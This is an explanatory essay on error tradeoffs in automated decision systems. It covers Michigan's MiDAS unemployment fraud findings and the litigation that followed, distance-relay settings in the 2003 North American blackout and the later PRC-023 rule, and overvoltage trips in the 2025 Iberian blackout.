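Investigators may have received different kinds of cases, so the gap between 85% and 44% does not measure how many errors they prevented. The two groups are also hard to separate. The table classes 64% of findings as decided by computer, but in court the agency estimated that only about 14.8% might have come from "auto-adjudication" as an earlier group of claimants used the term. The difference presumably depends on how findings that involved clerical steps by staff were classified.

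Claimants who appealed fared even better. Judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings they reviewed, according to a state audit described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). But people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this figure is weaker evidence about the findings as a whole.

A reversal did not always mean that the claimant was entitled to the money. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the original finding had relied on averaged wages. The reviewers reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often slow to do. An employer's failure to respond, which had previously counted against the claimant, now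 counted in the claimant's favour. The reviewers also overturned every finding based on an unanswered questionnaire.

The agency said it made only 5% of these reversals because there had been no overpayment. Across the whole review, it said, most people whose fraud findings it reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. These people may have owed the original sum but not the penalty.

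### A rough implied cost ratio

If every reversal was an error, the fully automatic process made 5.7 wrongful findings for each correct one. Running it was then worthwhile only if missing a fraud was at least 5.7 times as bad as making a wrongful finding. The average across all cases is the right figure for judging these rules because the agency could only switch them on or off.

The ratio of wrong fraud findings to correct ones depends heavily on how accurate the agency's review was. If a third of the reversed findings were real frauds that the agency could not prove, the ratio falls to 1.3. If all the reversals were right but a fifth of the upheld findings were wrong, it rises to 7.3. The 85% reversal rate also combines findings from several rules, which probably had different error rates.

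Counting cases also doesn't measure the size of the harm. If a typical overpayment was $3,000 and the penalty was $12,000, the agency would have demanded about $68,000 in undeserved penalties for each real $3,000 fraud the system caught. Much of this was never paid, because the agency often collected nothing. It refunded $20.8 million in all, or less than $500 per reversed finding. Some people lost much more than this average, which also excludes the distress of those who received a demand they could not pay.

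The ratio also does not show what the managers thought they were doing. Clayton Tierney, who led the modernization project, testified that he and a colleague had checked for a tendency to treat every overpayment as fraud and had not found one. If the managers believed most fraud findings were correct, they could have considered the two kinds of error equally bad and still approved the system.

### Who chose the rules

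The agency had been under pressure to catch more fraud. In 2011 the state's Auditor General estimated that missed overpayments and fraud had cost taxpayers $260 million (Michigan Public, 2011). The agency disputed the audit. By then the state had borrowed almost $4 billion from the federal government to pay benefits.

Court records contain a written recommendation, rare for an automatic system, to change how staff weighed missed fraud against wrongful findings of fraud. CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consulting company, advised the agency to reverse a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they considered it "too punitive on the claimant". Staff had in effect been setting their own balance between the two errors, and CSG wanted them to give more weight to missed fraud. It also suggested averaging wages when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures,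 and removing the questionnaire answers that led to a finding of no fraud.

CSG also recommended safeguards, according to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a companion ruling from the same court in December 2020. It wanted an examiner to review the computer's recommendations, and it wanted the questionnaire to state plainly that it concerned fraud and to show the amount at stake. The agency's new form did neither, and it dropped an earlier warning that failure to reply would lead to a finding of fraud. FAST Enterprises, the software company, wrote the code, but an agency witness testified that the agency alone controlled the decision rules.

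Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had once run the agency and later headed its policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud decision rules and that nobody acted on his advice. In its 2021 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the court could not establish which director had received the advice.

The legislature had set penalties that Government Technology called the highest in the nation, which gave the state a financial reason to find fraud. SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* cites a legislative estimate that the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. A bank loses a fee when it blocks a good payment, but Michigan could gain money from a wrongful fraud finding. Some of the fund's growth may predate MiDAS, and some of the penalties were deserved. The growth is evidence of an incentive, but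 the rulings do not describe anyone choosing a rule to raise revenue.

### How the errors came to light

Claimants, their lawyers and advocates complained first. In April 2015 a group of claimants sued state officials in federal court, and Detroit's Sugar Law Center later joined them in the case. That July the Auditor General criticized the agency's handling of undelivered mail. Agency employees were also warning the director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, that the system found fraud too often, and in August she had the automatic fraud decisions switched off.

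The Department of Labor reported in November 2015 that the agency's practices broke federal law. It objected that the agency found intent to commit fraud without having an employee assess it, based debts on averaged wages, and sent questionnaires that did not explain why it suspected fraud. In April 2016 the Auditor General gave its most serious rating to the agency's failure to gather evidence and explain its accusations.

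FOX 17, a television station in western Michigan, ran a series of reports on people wrongly accused. Another investigation, carried by Government Technology, used judges' decisions and internal records to look for faults in the data that MiDAS took from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe. Officials would neither confirm nor deny that there had been a problem. After the results of the first review became public in December 2016, Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, called for a review of all the remaining cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

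### Court rulings and the settlement

The 2015 federal lawsuit ended in a settlement in February 2017. The agency agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and to review its findings. Claimants received a new decision and a refund of any money the agency had wrongly taken, but no compensation for other losses.

The five claimants in the *Cahoo* case sought damages. In December 2020 the judge found "strong evidence" that the MiDAS procedures fell short of basic due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before the state takes someone's property. He accepted the use of averaged wages to choose cases for investigation, but called a fraud finding based only on them "neither fair nor impartial". But he refused to let the five sue on behalf of about 67,000 people, because the system's faults had affected people in different ways.

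In June 2023 the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals gave immunity to Moffet-Massey and Geskey, the last two officials in the case. *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* explains that the four remaining claimants had already stopped drawing benefits and had a chance to appeal before the state took anything from them. No earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful. The court left open whether the forms violated the Constitution, and the claims against the two companies were still pending.

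Bauserman and others sued the agency in state court, with more success. In 2019, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people had to file within six months of first losing property, which reduced the number who could recover anything. On July 26, 2022, the same court ruled 4–3 that claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. Two of the dissenting judges thought that only the legislature could create such a remedy. The third would have kept an older test for awarding damages and refused them in this case.

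The state announced a $20 million settlement on October 20, 2022, and a judge gave it final approval on January 29, 2024. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that about 3,000 people would share the money. That averages about $6,700 each before any legal fees. The judge called it "a 100 percent settlement or better" for those it covered (quoted in MIRS, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, 2024). The agency initially estimated that the automatic findings affected more than 40,000 people, so most of them received nothing from the settlement.

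### The agency's defence and what it changed

Moffet-Massey defended automatic findings even after she had stopped them. In September 2015 a Labor Department official wrote to her that an automated system is not allowed to decide that someone has committed fraud. She replied that her staff had spent "countless hours" studying federal rules and had found no such limit. The agency also argued that its employees had taken part in the five claimants' cases.

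Claimants bore some responsibility for replying, and they had to keep their addresses up to date. Someone opened Patti Jo Cahoo's online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding of fraud, and Cahoo admitted deleting the agency's emails. This weakens her claim that she knew nothing, but an unread message is poor evidence that she lied about why she left her job.

Since August 2015, trained staff have had to make every fraud finding. Michigan later passed a law against findings based solely on a computer-identified mismatch. The state replaced Moffet-Massey as director in 2017, and in 2022 the agency began working with the consulting company Deloitte on a $78 million successor to MiDAS, according to a letter from its later director, Dale (2023).

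Penalties became much rarer. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) reports that it opened 4,506 investigations into unreported pay or work in 2018 and imposed fraud penalties totalling $36,756. Cahoo's penalty alone had been $28,380. The figures don't show how many real frauds the agency missed as a result.

Missed actions drew attention again after the pandemic. WKAR's *Final audit of unemployment agency finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023) reports that state auditors found the agency had paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022. The surge in claims during the pandemic makes it hard to tell how much of this, if any, came from the agency's greater caution. In June 2026 the US Department of Labor, which had faulted Michigan's automatic findings in 2015, told states to combat unemployment fraud or face penalties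 (Mulvihill 2026, *US tells states to deal with unemployment fraud*).

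## Distance relays and the North American blackout of August 2003

A distance relay estimates how far away a short circuit is and disconnects the line if that distance is within a set range. It acts within seconds at most, and the power that the line was carrying shifts immediately onto neighbouring lines. On 14 August 2003, a relay in Ohio disconnected a line that was overloaded but had no short circuit, and within minutes much of the northeastern United States and Ontario lost power.

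### How the relay measures distance

A power line's impedance, its opposition to alternating current, grows with its length. On a typical 345-kilovolt (kV) line, it is about 0.6 ohms per mile. When a tree or a fallen wire causes a short circuit, or fault, the voltage at that point drops to almost nothing. The voltage at the relay is then just what drives the current through the wire between the relay and the fault, so dividing it by the current gives the impedance of that stretch. If a relay measures 108,000 volts and 6,000 amperes, the impedance is 18 ohms and the fault is about 30 miles away. In normal service the voltage is higher and the current much lower, so a 345 kV line carrying 1,000 amperes gives a reading of about 199 ohms.

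The relay trips the line when the reading falls below a set value, known as its reach. Most distance relays have several zones, each with its own reach and delay. Typical values are:

| Zone | What it covers | Delay before tripping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About the first 80% of the line | None |
| 2 | The whole line and a margin beyond it | About a third of a second |
| 3 | The next line as well | A second or more |

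Zone 1 stops short of the far end because a small measuring error could otherwise make it trip for a fault on the next line. Zone 3 is a backup that cuts the current if a fault occurs on the next line and the relay or circuit breaker there fails. Otherwise, the current could melt conductors, wreck a transformer or, in dry country, start a fire. Zone 3's delay gives the nearer relay time to act first.

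### When heavy load looks like a fault

The reading also falls when a healthy line carries a lot of current at a low voltage. This tends to happen when other lines are already out of service, so a long-reaching relay is most likely to trip needlessly when losing another line would be most dangerous. The delay doesn't prevent these trips, because an overload can last for many minutes.

Suppose a relay protects a 60-mile line (36 ohms) and must also back up the 100-mile line beyond it (60 ohms). A reach of 96 ohms would be enough if no other lines fed the station where the two meet, but other lines usually do. If they supply two-thirds of the current flowing into a fault at the far end of the second line, that line carries three times the current that the relay measures. The relay then reads 36 + 3 × 60 = 216 ohms, so it needs a reach of at least 216 ohms to detect the fault.

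The relay can partly distinguish a fault from load by how far the current lags the voltage. The lag is about 85 degrees of the alternating cycle in a fault on a high-voltage line, and about 30 degrees or less under heavy load. Many relays trip when the measured impedance falls inside a circle on an impedance diagram, and this circle extends only 57% as far at 30 degrees as at 85 degrees. A reach of 216 ohms for faults thus becomes 124 ohms for load. If the voltage sags to 85% of normal, the relay trips at a load of about 1,370 amperes, although a line like this might be able to carry 2,000 amperes for hours.

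### Dependability and security

Adding relays can improve either dependability (tripping for every real fault) or security (not tripping otherwise), depending on how engineers combine the relays' outputs. The table assumes that each relay, independently of the others, misses 1% of faults and trips needlessly in 1% of the disturbances that don't call for a trip. Both rates are invented.

| Arrangement | Faults missed | Needless trips |
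|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 1% |
| Two relays, either can trip the line | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two relays, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three relays, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Utilities commonly put two relays on an important line and let either one trip it. This favours dependability (tripping when there is a fault) over security (not tripping when there is none). Two-out-of-three voting improves both compared with a single relay, but needs three relays and more wiring. The improvement depends on the relays failing independently. If an engineer copies the same wrong setting into all three, they can all trip wrongly at once.

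Relays at the two ends of a line can also exchange signals. Pond, Lu and Mack (2009), in *Dependability Versus Security*, compare two common ways to do this. In a permissive scheme, each end trips quickly only if the other end signals that it has also detected a fault in the direction of the line. In a blocking scheme, each end waits up to a thirtieth of a second, then trips unless the other end signals that the fault lies elsewhere. If the communication channel fails, the permissive scheme may be slow to clear a real fault, while the blocking scheme may disconnect a healthy line because of a fault on its neighbour. Engineers have to decide in advance which of these risks to accept.

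### Before the relays acted

The blackout began around Cleveland and Akron, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. In its final report of July 2004, NERC, then a voluntary electricity industry council, traced the causes to failures in tree-trimming and monitoring. FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working at 14:14. The company's computer staff took at least 40 minutes to notice that anything was wrong, and even then did not realize that the alarms had failed. The operators went more than 90 minutes without a new alarm before they began to suspect a problem.

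Starting at 15:05, three of FirstEnergy's 345 kV lines touched trees that the company had allowed to grow too close, and tripped. These trips were correct, because each line had a real fault. Their load moved onto smaller lines, and sixteen 138 kV lines then failed, according to *The August 2003 Blackout*, an MIT student paper by Kahl and Vasovski based largely on the official US–Canadian inquiry. That left the 345 kV line between the Sammis power station and the Star substation badly overloaded.

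Other organizations could have helped. MISO, the regional coordinator that oversaw FirstEnergy, had no working model of the grid for most of the afternoon. PJM, the coordinator next door, knew of a possible overload on Sammis–Star as early as 15:48, but the two coordinators had no effective procedure for handling problems near their shared border.

### The cascade

At 16:05:57 a zone 3 relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line. High current and low voltage had brought the measured impedance within the relay's reach, although the line had no fault.

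The power took other routes into northern Ohio and overloaded those too. The 345 kV line from Muskingum through Ohio Central to Galion tripped at 16:08:59, and seven seconds later a zone 3 relay again tripped a line, this time from East Lima to Fostoria Central. Power plants in Ohio and Michigan began to shut down. Starting at 16:10:36, a series of trips over about three seconds split Michigan's grid into an eastern and a western part and cut the link between Cleveland and Pennsylvania along Lake Erie. Power then surged from Pennsylvania through New York and Ontario towards Detroit and Cleveland, and before 16:11 relays had begun to separate New York from Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Kahl and Vasovski report that the blackout cut off about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand, and that parts of the United States were without power for up to four days.

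The relays that opened at Sammis–Star and East Lima operated as they were set. A vote among three relays would not have prevented the trips, since relays with the same reach would have taken the same reading and all tripped. Some trips in the cascade probably prevented a great deal of damage that would have taken months to repair, because they disconnected lines and generators during violent power swings.

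NERC did not count relay settings among the causes of the blackout. It defined a cause as something without which the blackout would not have happened, and it considered only problems before the Sammis–Star line tripped at 16:05:57, because by then the installed equipment could hardly have stopped the cascade. NERC judged that the role of zone 3 relays did not meet this test, so it listed that role among other deficiencies, for further study. NERC also traced each cause to what people and organizations had done or failed to do, since "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose." Someone chose the relay's reach too, but NERC left that choice off the list of causes partly because it did not look for causes after the Sammis–Star trip.

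It's hard to say how much a shorter reach would have changed. Without the trip, the overloaded Sammis–Star line would have kept heating up and sagging, and might have hit a tree or otherwise failed. It might also have lasted long enough for PJM or MISO to get through to FirstEnergy. The case against the settings is stronger for the grid as a whole, where many long-reaching relays were set to trip under the same conditions.

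The two errors also harmed different people. A utility that gives its relays a long reach protects mainly its own equipment and the people near its lines. If one of those relays trips needlessly when the grid is strained, people several states away may lose power. Each utility therefore had good reason to prefer dependability, even where the region would have been better off with more security.

### The rule that followed: PRC-023

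The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which succeeded an earlier body with the same initials, writes reliability standards that become mandatory in the United States when the regulator FERC approves them. NERC's board approved PRC-023, the standard on relays and heavy load, on 12 February 2008. FERC approved it on 18 March 2010, more than six years after the blackout, and ordered further work on relays that trip during power swings, according to FERC's *Relay Performance During Stable Power Swings Reliability Standard*.

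The main criterion appears in NERC's *Determination of Practical Transmission Relaying Loadability Settings V1.1* (2024), a guide to the current version. A relay must not trip at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating, using the rating for the period closest to four hours. For a distance relay, engineers must assume that the voltage is 85% of normal and that the current lags it by 30 degrees. The lowest reading at which the relay must still hold is therefore

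*Z* = 0.85 × *V* / (√3 × 1.5 × *I*),

where *V* is the line's rated voltage and *I* its rated current. For a 345 kV line rated at 2,000 amperes, this gives

*Z* = 0.85 × 345,000 / (√3 × 1.5 × 2,000) ≈ 56.4 ohms.

When the current lags by 30 degrees, the relay may trip only at readings below 56.4 ohms. The setting from the earlier example, which trips at 124 ohms, would break this rule.

NERC says the rule is meant to keep relays from interrupting operators' attempts to relieve an overload. Lines and transformers can usually tolerate some overload for a while. A transformer, for example, can normally carry 150% of its maximum nameplate rating for several minutes without appreciably shortening its service life. The standard therefore leaves decisions about overloads to control room operators instead of relays. This is sensible if the operators know about the overload, but FirstEnergy's operators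 did not.

The 150% figure combines an estimate of what the line can carry for 15 minutes with a safety margin. The study behind it did not separate the two. NERC later decided that a 15% margin was enough, so a utility that has worked out its line's 15-minute rating may use 115% of that rating instead. If the rating is 2,300 amperes, the limit becomes 64 ohms, which gives the relay somewhat more reach.

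Other criteria cover lines that could never carry 150% of their rating. The longer a line is, the less power it can transfer, regardless of how much current its wires could withstand. A 200-mile, 345 kV line with a reactance of 120 ohms (nearly all of its impedance) can carry at most about 2,350 amperes under NERC's cautious assumptions. Adding 15% gives 2,700 amperes, which sets the relay's limit at about 63 ohms. A utility may use whichever criterion suits the line, but NERC requires the relay to still detect all faults on the equipment it protects.

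A relay that fully complies with the rule may still disconnect a healthy line if the voltage falls well below 85% of nominal or the current rises above 150% of the line's rating.

### The backup reach it gives up

With a circular tripping region, a limit of 56.4 ohms for load allows a reach of about 98 ohms for faults. That is more than enough for the 60-mile line in the example, but the relay needed 216 ohms to back up the whole next line. At 98 ohms it covers only about the first 35 of that line's 100 miles. If a fault occurs further out and the equipment there fails to clear it, the relay will not respond at first. Once the other lines feeding the station have tripped, the reading drops to at most 96 ohms and the relay can act. However, the relays on those lines may have the same difficulty detecting the fault.

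Engineers can recover much of this in other ways. Modern relays let them cut a notch out of the tripping region around the angles typical of load, so that zone 3 can keep its full reach for most faults. However, a fault through something with high resistance, such as a tree, can resemble load, so the relay may not trip. Engineers can also install backup at the next station, using a second relay and a device that opens the surrounding breakers if the faulty line's own breaker sticks. This greatly reduces the need for backup from a distant relay. Utilities can also compare the current at both ends of a line. Load current enters at one end and leaves at the other, so even a very heavy load does not register as a fault. This comparison requires a fast and reliable communication channel.

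These alternatives cost money, but they weaken the old argument that a utility must accept needless trips under heavy load to have good backup. Avoiding those trips while keeping good backup was much harder with electromechanical relays.

### How utilities count relay errors

The power grid is unusual among the systems described so far because utilities must report relay errors to a national database, NERC's Misoperation Information Data Analysis System (MIDAS, unrelated to Michigan's MiDAS). NERC defines a misoperation as a protection system's failure to operate as intended, which covers missed, slow and needless trips. For each misoperation, utilities record whether there was a fault at the time and assign a cause, such as an incorrect setting, a failed relay or a wiring mistake. They also count all operations so that error rates can be calculated. NERC's *MIDAS In Depth Training* (2021)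 divides these operations into correct trips, unintended trips and failures to trip.

The database treats all the relays protecting a piece of equipment as one system. If one of two duplicate relays fails but the other trips the line in time, the system has worked correctly, so there is no misoperation to report. A zone 3 relay that misses a distant fault because PRC-023 limits its reach has presumably also operated as intended. The database therefore isn't well suited to measuring how much backup protection the rule removes.

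North American utilities reported 1,085 misoperations in 19,370 operations in 2024, or 5.6%, according to NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025). The rate had been 6.4% in 2020. It ranged from 4.3% in Texas to 12.3% in the region covering New York, New England and eastern Canada. Bernhagen reports in *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* that the Midwest rate was nearly 6% in 2024 and probably similar in 2025. WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) lists 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations in the West, or 4.3%, for the last three months of 2025.

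These rates depend on the weather as well as on the relays. Lightning causes many faults, which relays correctly respond to by tripping. A calm year has fewer correct trips, so the misoperation rate can rise even if the relays perform as before. NERC attributes the high rate in the Northeast partly to this effect, along with flooding, repeated failures of the same equipment and a change in how one company reported its errors.

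Most misoperations are needless trips, by far the largest category in *NERC MISOPS*, a study for the US Department of Energy. In the West, only six of the 53 misoperations in late 2025 were missed or slow trips during a fault, and WECC considered even that number unusually high. WECC considers these errors more severe than needless trips because the fault lasts longer and more distant relays have to clear it.

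The split between needless trips and missed faults fits a preference for dependability, but it doesn't show how strong that preference is, because healthy lines greatly outnumber faulty ones at any moment and relays have far more chances to trip needlessly than to miss a fault. The share of trips that were correct gives only a lower bound on how bad utilities consider a missed fault relative to a needless trip. If every misoperation in 2024 had been a needless trip, about 94% of trips would still have been correct, which implies that utilities treat a missed fault as at least 0.06 times as bad as a needless trip. That bound is too low to be informative, because most faults are so obvious that almost any setting would catch them.

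NERC's *Misoperations Impact Score* assigns explicit weights to each error's type, cause, voltage and equipment. When there is no fault, the value for type is 0.333 for a needless trip and 0.167 for a slow one. In 2024, a protection system failed to disconnect a generator during a fault because of a mistake workers had left behind, and this misoperation scored 0.94 out of a possible 1. The score is more open than most systems in this field, but it is a poor measure of harm. The lowest possible overall score is about 0.30, so the worst misoperation counts only about three times as much as the mildest. An error of unknown cause scores higher than a known equipment failure because it is more likely to happen again, although the harm may be the same.

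### Wrong settings and deliberate ones

Incorrect settings and relay failures are the most common causes of misoperations across North America. According to WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025), incorrect settings caused 41% of misoperations in the West in 2024, and relay failures caused 14%. Cases involving incorrect settings rose by nearly 60% from the year before, although the overall misoperation rate was the lowest in five years.

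ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment*, which covers a region that includes Ohio, attributes 39% of misoperations between 2020 and 2024 to human error, 44% to equipment and 17% to unknown or other causes. The human errors include test switches left open and settings loaded into the wrong relay. MRO, which oversees reliability in the Midwest, notes that rushed construction can leave too little time to test new relays properly.

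Most of these are plain mistakes that involved no weighing of harms. But the incorrect settings probably also include some deliberate choices. An engineer may choose a very sensitive setting knowing that the relay will sometimes trip needlessly. If it does, the report may well list the setting as incorrect, and nobody looking at the database could tell that it was deliberate.

The reports also depend on the utilities that made the errors. ReliabilityFirst has a group of engineers review them every quarter, but finds that utilities often decline to correct an entry or forget to update it when they discover the real cause. Hargrave (2026) explains in *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG* that NERC is planning an annual analysis with more technical detail, starting with incorrect settings and relay failures. In July, NERC (2026) expected a first draft in August. NERC is also likely to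 make more fields in the database compulsory, which could take a couple of years.

### Settings that swing back and forth

Pond and colleagues, two engineers from the utility National Grid and one from a relay manufacturer, describe how utilities often revise relay settings. After a relay fails to trip for a fault, the utility makes it more sensitive. Several years may pass without trouble before the relay trips needlessly. The utility is then tempted to undo the change, which starts the cycle again. They write from experience and give no figures on how often this happens.

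In one of their examples, a permissive scheme, an end of a line that is too weakly supplied to detect a fault can "echo" the other end's signal and so allow the trip. Utilities had also added very sensitive current detectors to catch faults through high resistance. On lines of 230 kV and above, such a detector can respond to a fault 1,000 miles away. In Massachusetts, a measuring error caused a line with this arrangement to trip needlessly. Some utilities have since turned the echo off, accepting that slower backup protection will have to clear some faults.

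If a bad event exposes a mistake in the calculations, it is right to change the setting. But if the relay worked as designed, one failure is little evidence of how often each type of error will occur, and no evidence of how harmful each type is. A utility that adjusts its settings in response to the latest event is in effect changing, from year to year, how harmful it considers one type of error relative to the other.

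Pond and colleagues argue that modern relays can provide both dependability and security "without compromising either", but their own remedies are more modest. For example, they suggest that the most sensitive detectors wait five to seven cycles, about a tenth of a second, before tripping. This prevents many needless trips, but the faults that are hardest to detect then last longer. The tradeoff is still worthwhile because the delay affects only those faults.

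They also suggest that relays could switch schemes as conditions change, using a blocking scheme when dependability matters more and a permissive one when security does. A utility with three relays on a line could let any one of them trip it on a quiet day and require two to agree when the grid is under stress. Tripping a healthy line may inconvenience nobody when neighbouring lines have spare capacity, but it can start a cascade on an afternoon like that of 14 August 2003. Suppose a missed fault is 99 times as bad as a needless trip on the quiet day and only four times as bad under stress. The relay should then trip when the chance of a fault is above 1% on the quiet day and above 20% under stress.

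A missed fault also does more harm on a stressed grid, where a short circuit that lasts too long can knock generators out of step. Security therefore deserves more weight under stress only if the harm from a needless trip grows faster than the harm from a missed fault. Engineers would have to check this for each part of the network. The relays would also need a signal that the grid is under stress. If that signal had come from FirstEnergy's control room in 2003, the relays might well have stayed in their settings for normal conditions, because the operators there did not know how many lines they had lost.

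## Overvoltage protection and the Iberian blackout of April 2025

Overvoltage protection disconnects a generator, a transformer or a solar inverter (which converts a solar panel's direct current to alternating current) when the voltage it measures gets too high. On 28 April 2025 it disconnected wind and solar plants across Spain within about 20 seconds, and the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up an expert panel to investigate. In its final report of March 2026, the panel called the blackout the first in Europe caused by overvoltage.

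### What the relay protects

High voltage can break down the insulation around a conductor and cause a short circuit. It can also overheat a transformer's iron core and destroy the transistors in an inverter almost instantly. The damage depends on both the voltage and how long it lasts. Most equipment tolerates a small excess for a while but not a large one. Many relays therefore have a lower threshold with a delay and a higher one with little or no delay. A relay can err by disconnecting a plant that would have been unharmed or by leaving a plant connected until something breaks.

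### Why one disconnection leads to another

The feedback depends on reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth between equipment and the grid in every cycle of alternating current without doing any work. Its unit is the megavolt-ampere reactive (MVAr). Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and supplying it raises the voltage. A long high-voltage line supplies reactive power when it carries little current, so a lightly loaded grid tends to have a high voltage.

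Many Spanish wind and solar plants were absorbing reactive power that morning, which held the voltage down. When a relay disconnects such a plant, the absorption stops and the voltage rises at neighbouring plants. The lines that carried the plant's output also carry less power, which can raise the voltage further. If the voltage reaches the relay setting at another plant, that plant disconnects too, and the process repeats.

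Suppose four plants have relays set at 437, 439, 442 and 445 kilovolts (kV), and each disconnection raises the voltage by 3 kV. If the voltage reaches 437 kV, the first plant trips and the voltage rises to 440. That trips the second plant, which raises it to 443, and soon all four are gone. If the first relay had been set at 440 kV, none of them would have tripped. (These figures are invented, and in a real grid the rise differs from place to place.)

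A plant can start the process without tripping, simply by reducing its output. Most Spanish renewable plants ran at a "fixed power factor", meaning they absorbed reactive power in constant proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. In *The Iberian Blackout*, Alalem Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate that a plant with a typical power factor of 0.98 absorbs about 0.2 MVAr for each megawatt (MW) it produces. A 500 MW fall in output therefore removes about 100 MVAr of absorption, even if the voltage is already too high.

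### Ninety seconds on 28 April

The trouble started with oscillations, which are swings in power and voltage across the grid. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed summary of the final report, describes two episodes. The first lasted from 12:03 to 12:08 and came from a power converter in southern Spain. The second, from 12:19 to 12:22, was a slower swing between distant parts of the European grid.

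Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing Spain's exports. These steps also raised the voltage, because the extra lines supplied reactive power and the lower exports left lines less loaded. During the oscillations' low-voltage phases, operators had also switched off some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E's press briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). Operators had to switch on the rest by hand.

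At 12:32 the voltage was below 420 kV and the oscillations had died down. The table lists the events that followed, based on Power Magazine's account and the panel's briefing.

| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output | About 500 MW |
| About the same time | Smaller wind and solar units reduce output or disconnect | 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on overvoltage | 355 MW |
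| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz trip | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France trip | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops | |

Alalem Albustami and Taha report that the plants behind the Granada transformer were absorbing 165 MVAr just before it tripped. That was more reactive power absorption than the grid had lost through the entire 500 MW reduction in output, if the plants that reduced output ran at the typical power factor.

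As generation disappeared, the frequency fell and an automatic scheme began cutting off customers. The scheme worked as designed, but it was meant for a shortage of generation, and cutting off customers when voltage is already too high can push it up further. The panel's simulations also indicate that heavier rotating machinery, which slows changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

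The blackout was complete by about 12:33:30. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. At least eight people may have died from related causes, such as candle fires and generator fumes.

### A margin of five kilovolts or none

Under European rules, a 400 kV grid should run between 380 and 420 kV. Spain allowed up to 435 kV under a 1998 grid code, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Power Magazine describes the higher limit as applying in transient conditions. According to the panel's briefing, the Spanish regulator confirmed that such voltages could occasionally occur.

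Spanish plants had to stay connected up to either 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The grid could lawfully reach 435 kV, which left a margin of zero for the first group and 5 kV for the second before they could lawfully disconnect. With a limit of 420 kV, as in Portugal, the margins would have been 15 and 20 kV.

The way relays reset could eliminate even the 5 kV margin. Many relays start a timer when the voltage reaches the setting and stop it only when the voltage has fallen somewhat lower. In a relay set at 440 kV that resets at 98% of that, the timer runs until the voltage falls below 431.2 kV. A brief spike to 440 kV followed by a steady 433 kV would therefore trip the plant, although Spain's rules allowed 433 kV.

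A higher operating limit for the grid presumably saves money, because the operator needs less equipment to hold the voltage down, but it leaves less room for a sudden rise. That room was the difference between the grid's limit and the plants' limit, so someone who examined only one of them could have missed the tradeoff.

### Trips that broke the rules

At least ten trips did not comply with the requirements, according to Digital Substation. Some relays had thresholds below the required voltage. Others tripped the plant instantly, so even a momentary spike could disconnect it. Some also measured the voltage away from the plant's grid connection point, where the requirements apply.

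The point at which a relay measures voltage matters because a transformer can pass on too high a voltage even when the grid is within limits. Suppose a transformer between the 400 kV grid and a 220 kV collector network, which gathers power from several plants, is set to deliver 230 kV when the grid is at 395 kV. If the grid rises to 417.9 kV and nobody readjusts the transformer, the collector network rises to about 243 kV. A relay there set at 242 kV (10% above nominal) will trip, although the grid is below even the stricter European limit of 420 kV. This transformer setting is invented, but the 400 kV side of the Granada transformer was at 417.9 kV when it tripped, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the panel's earlier factual report. Near Badajoz, the last readings were between 429.9 and 434.0 kV, also below the voltage at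 which the rules let a plant disconnect.

The relay in such a case may still be protecting equipment from a real overvoltage on its own side of the transformer. The problem then is how the plant's owner designed or adjusted the local network, and raising the relay setting could expose the equipment to damage.

The number of non-compliant trips may be higher than ten. The panel could not determine why some plants disconnected, because their owners said they had no fault recordings, according to a passage quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026). Those unexplained trips could have been further violations or entirely lawful. North American utilities, by contrast, must report every misoperation of their transmission relays and assign it a cause.

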